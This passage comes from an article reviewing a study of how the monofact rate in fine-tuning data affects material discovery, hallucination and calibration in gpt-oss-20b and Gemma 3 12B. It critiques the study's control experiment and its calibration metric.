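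In the main experiment, on materials science, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to name a material from its chemical elements, required properties and a description of its structure with the elements removed. The first stage of training used 10,000 examples, and the second used 4,000 with written reasoning. The test materials entered a public database after the training snapshot. A monofact here was a set of elements that appeared once in the training data.

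Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both models. With no monofacts, gpt-oss-20b correctly named 21.3% of the test materials at least once in 16 attempts. That share rose to 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all of them were. Giving the model more time to reason raised the scores, but the trend remained. A second task, predicting a single edit to a DNA sequence, gave similar results.

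The theory only partly explains this. Under the theory, a higher monofact rate should lead a model to produce more unseen statements, both true and false. That happened on held-out materials from the older snapshot. On the newer test materials, 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate. Discoveries rose there because a larger share of the unseen statements was correct, so hallucinations fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needn't apply to the newer materials, which come from a different distribution.

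They also checked whether greater variety in the training data, rather than monofacts themselves, explained the rise in discovery. They fixed the training set at 10,000 examples covering 5,000 sets of elements, and discovery still rose with the monofact rate. But in this control, raising the monofact rate also gives some sets more examples. With no monofacts, every set has two examples. At a monofact rate of 40%, 4,000 sets have one example and the other 1,000 have six. The improvement could come from the sets with six examples.

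The test most relevant to calibration compared one pass over the whole second-stage training set with three or five. Extra passes don't change a bigram model, but a neural network keeps adjusting to data it has already seen. After one pass, calibration error was about the same at every monofact rate. After three or five passes, calibration error rose with the monofact rate, and discovery no longer rose with it. Extra passes helped when there were few monofacts, but a single pass was best when there were many.

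Uzunoglu and colleagues read this as confirmation that miscalibration weakens the link between monofacts and discovery. But they measured calibration error with a binned ECE, which compares how often a formula came up in the 16 attempts with how often such formulas were correct. Their theorem uses Mis, which compares the model's probabilities with the distribution of its training data. Either error can change without the other. Extra passes also increase memorisation, which could reduce discovery even if miscalibration had no effect.
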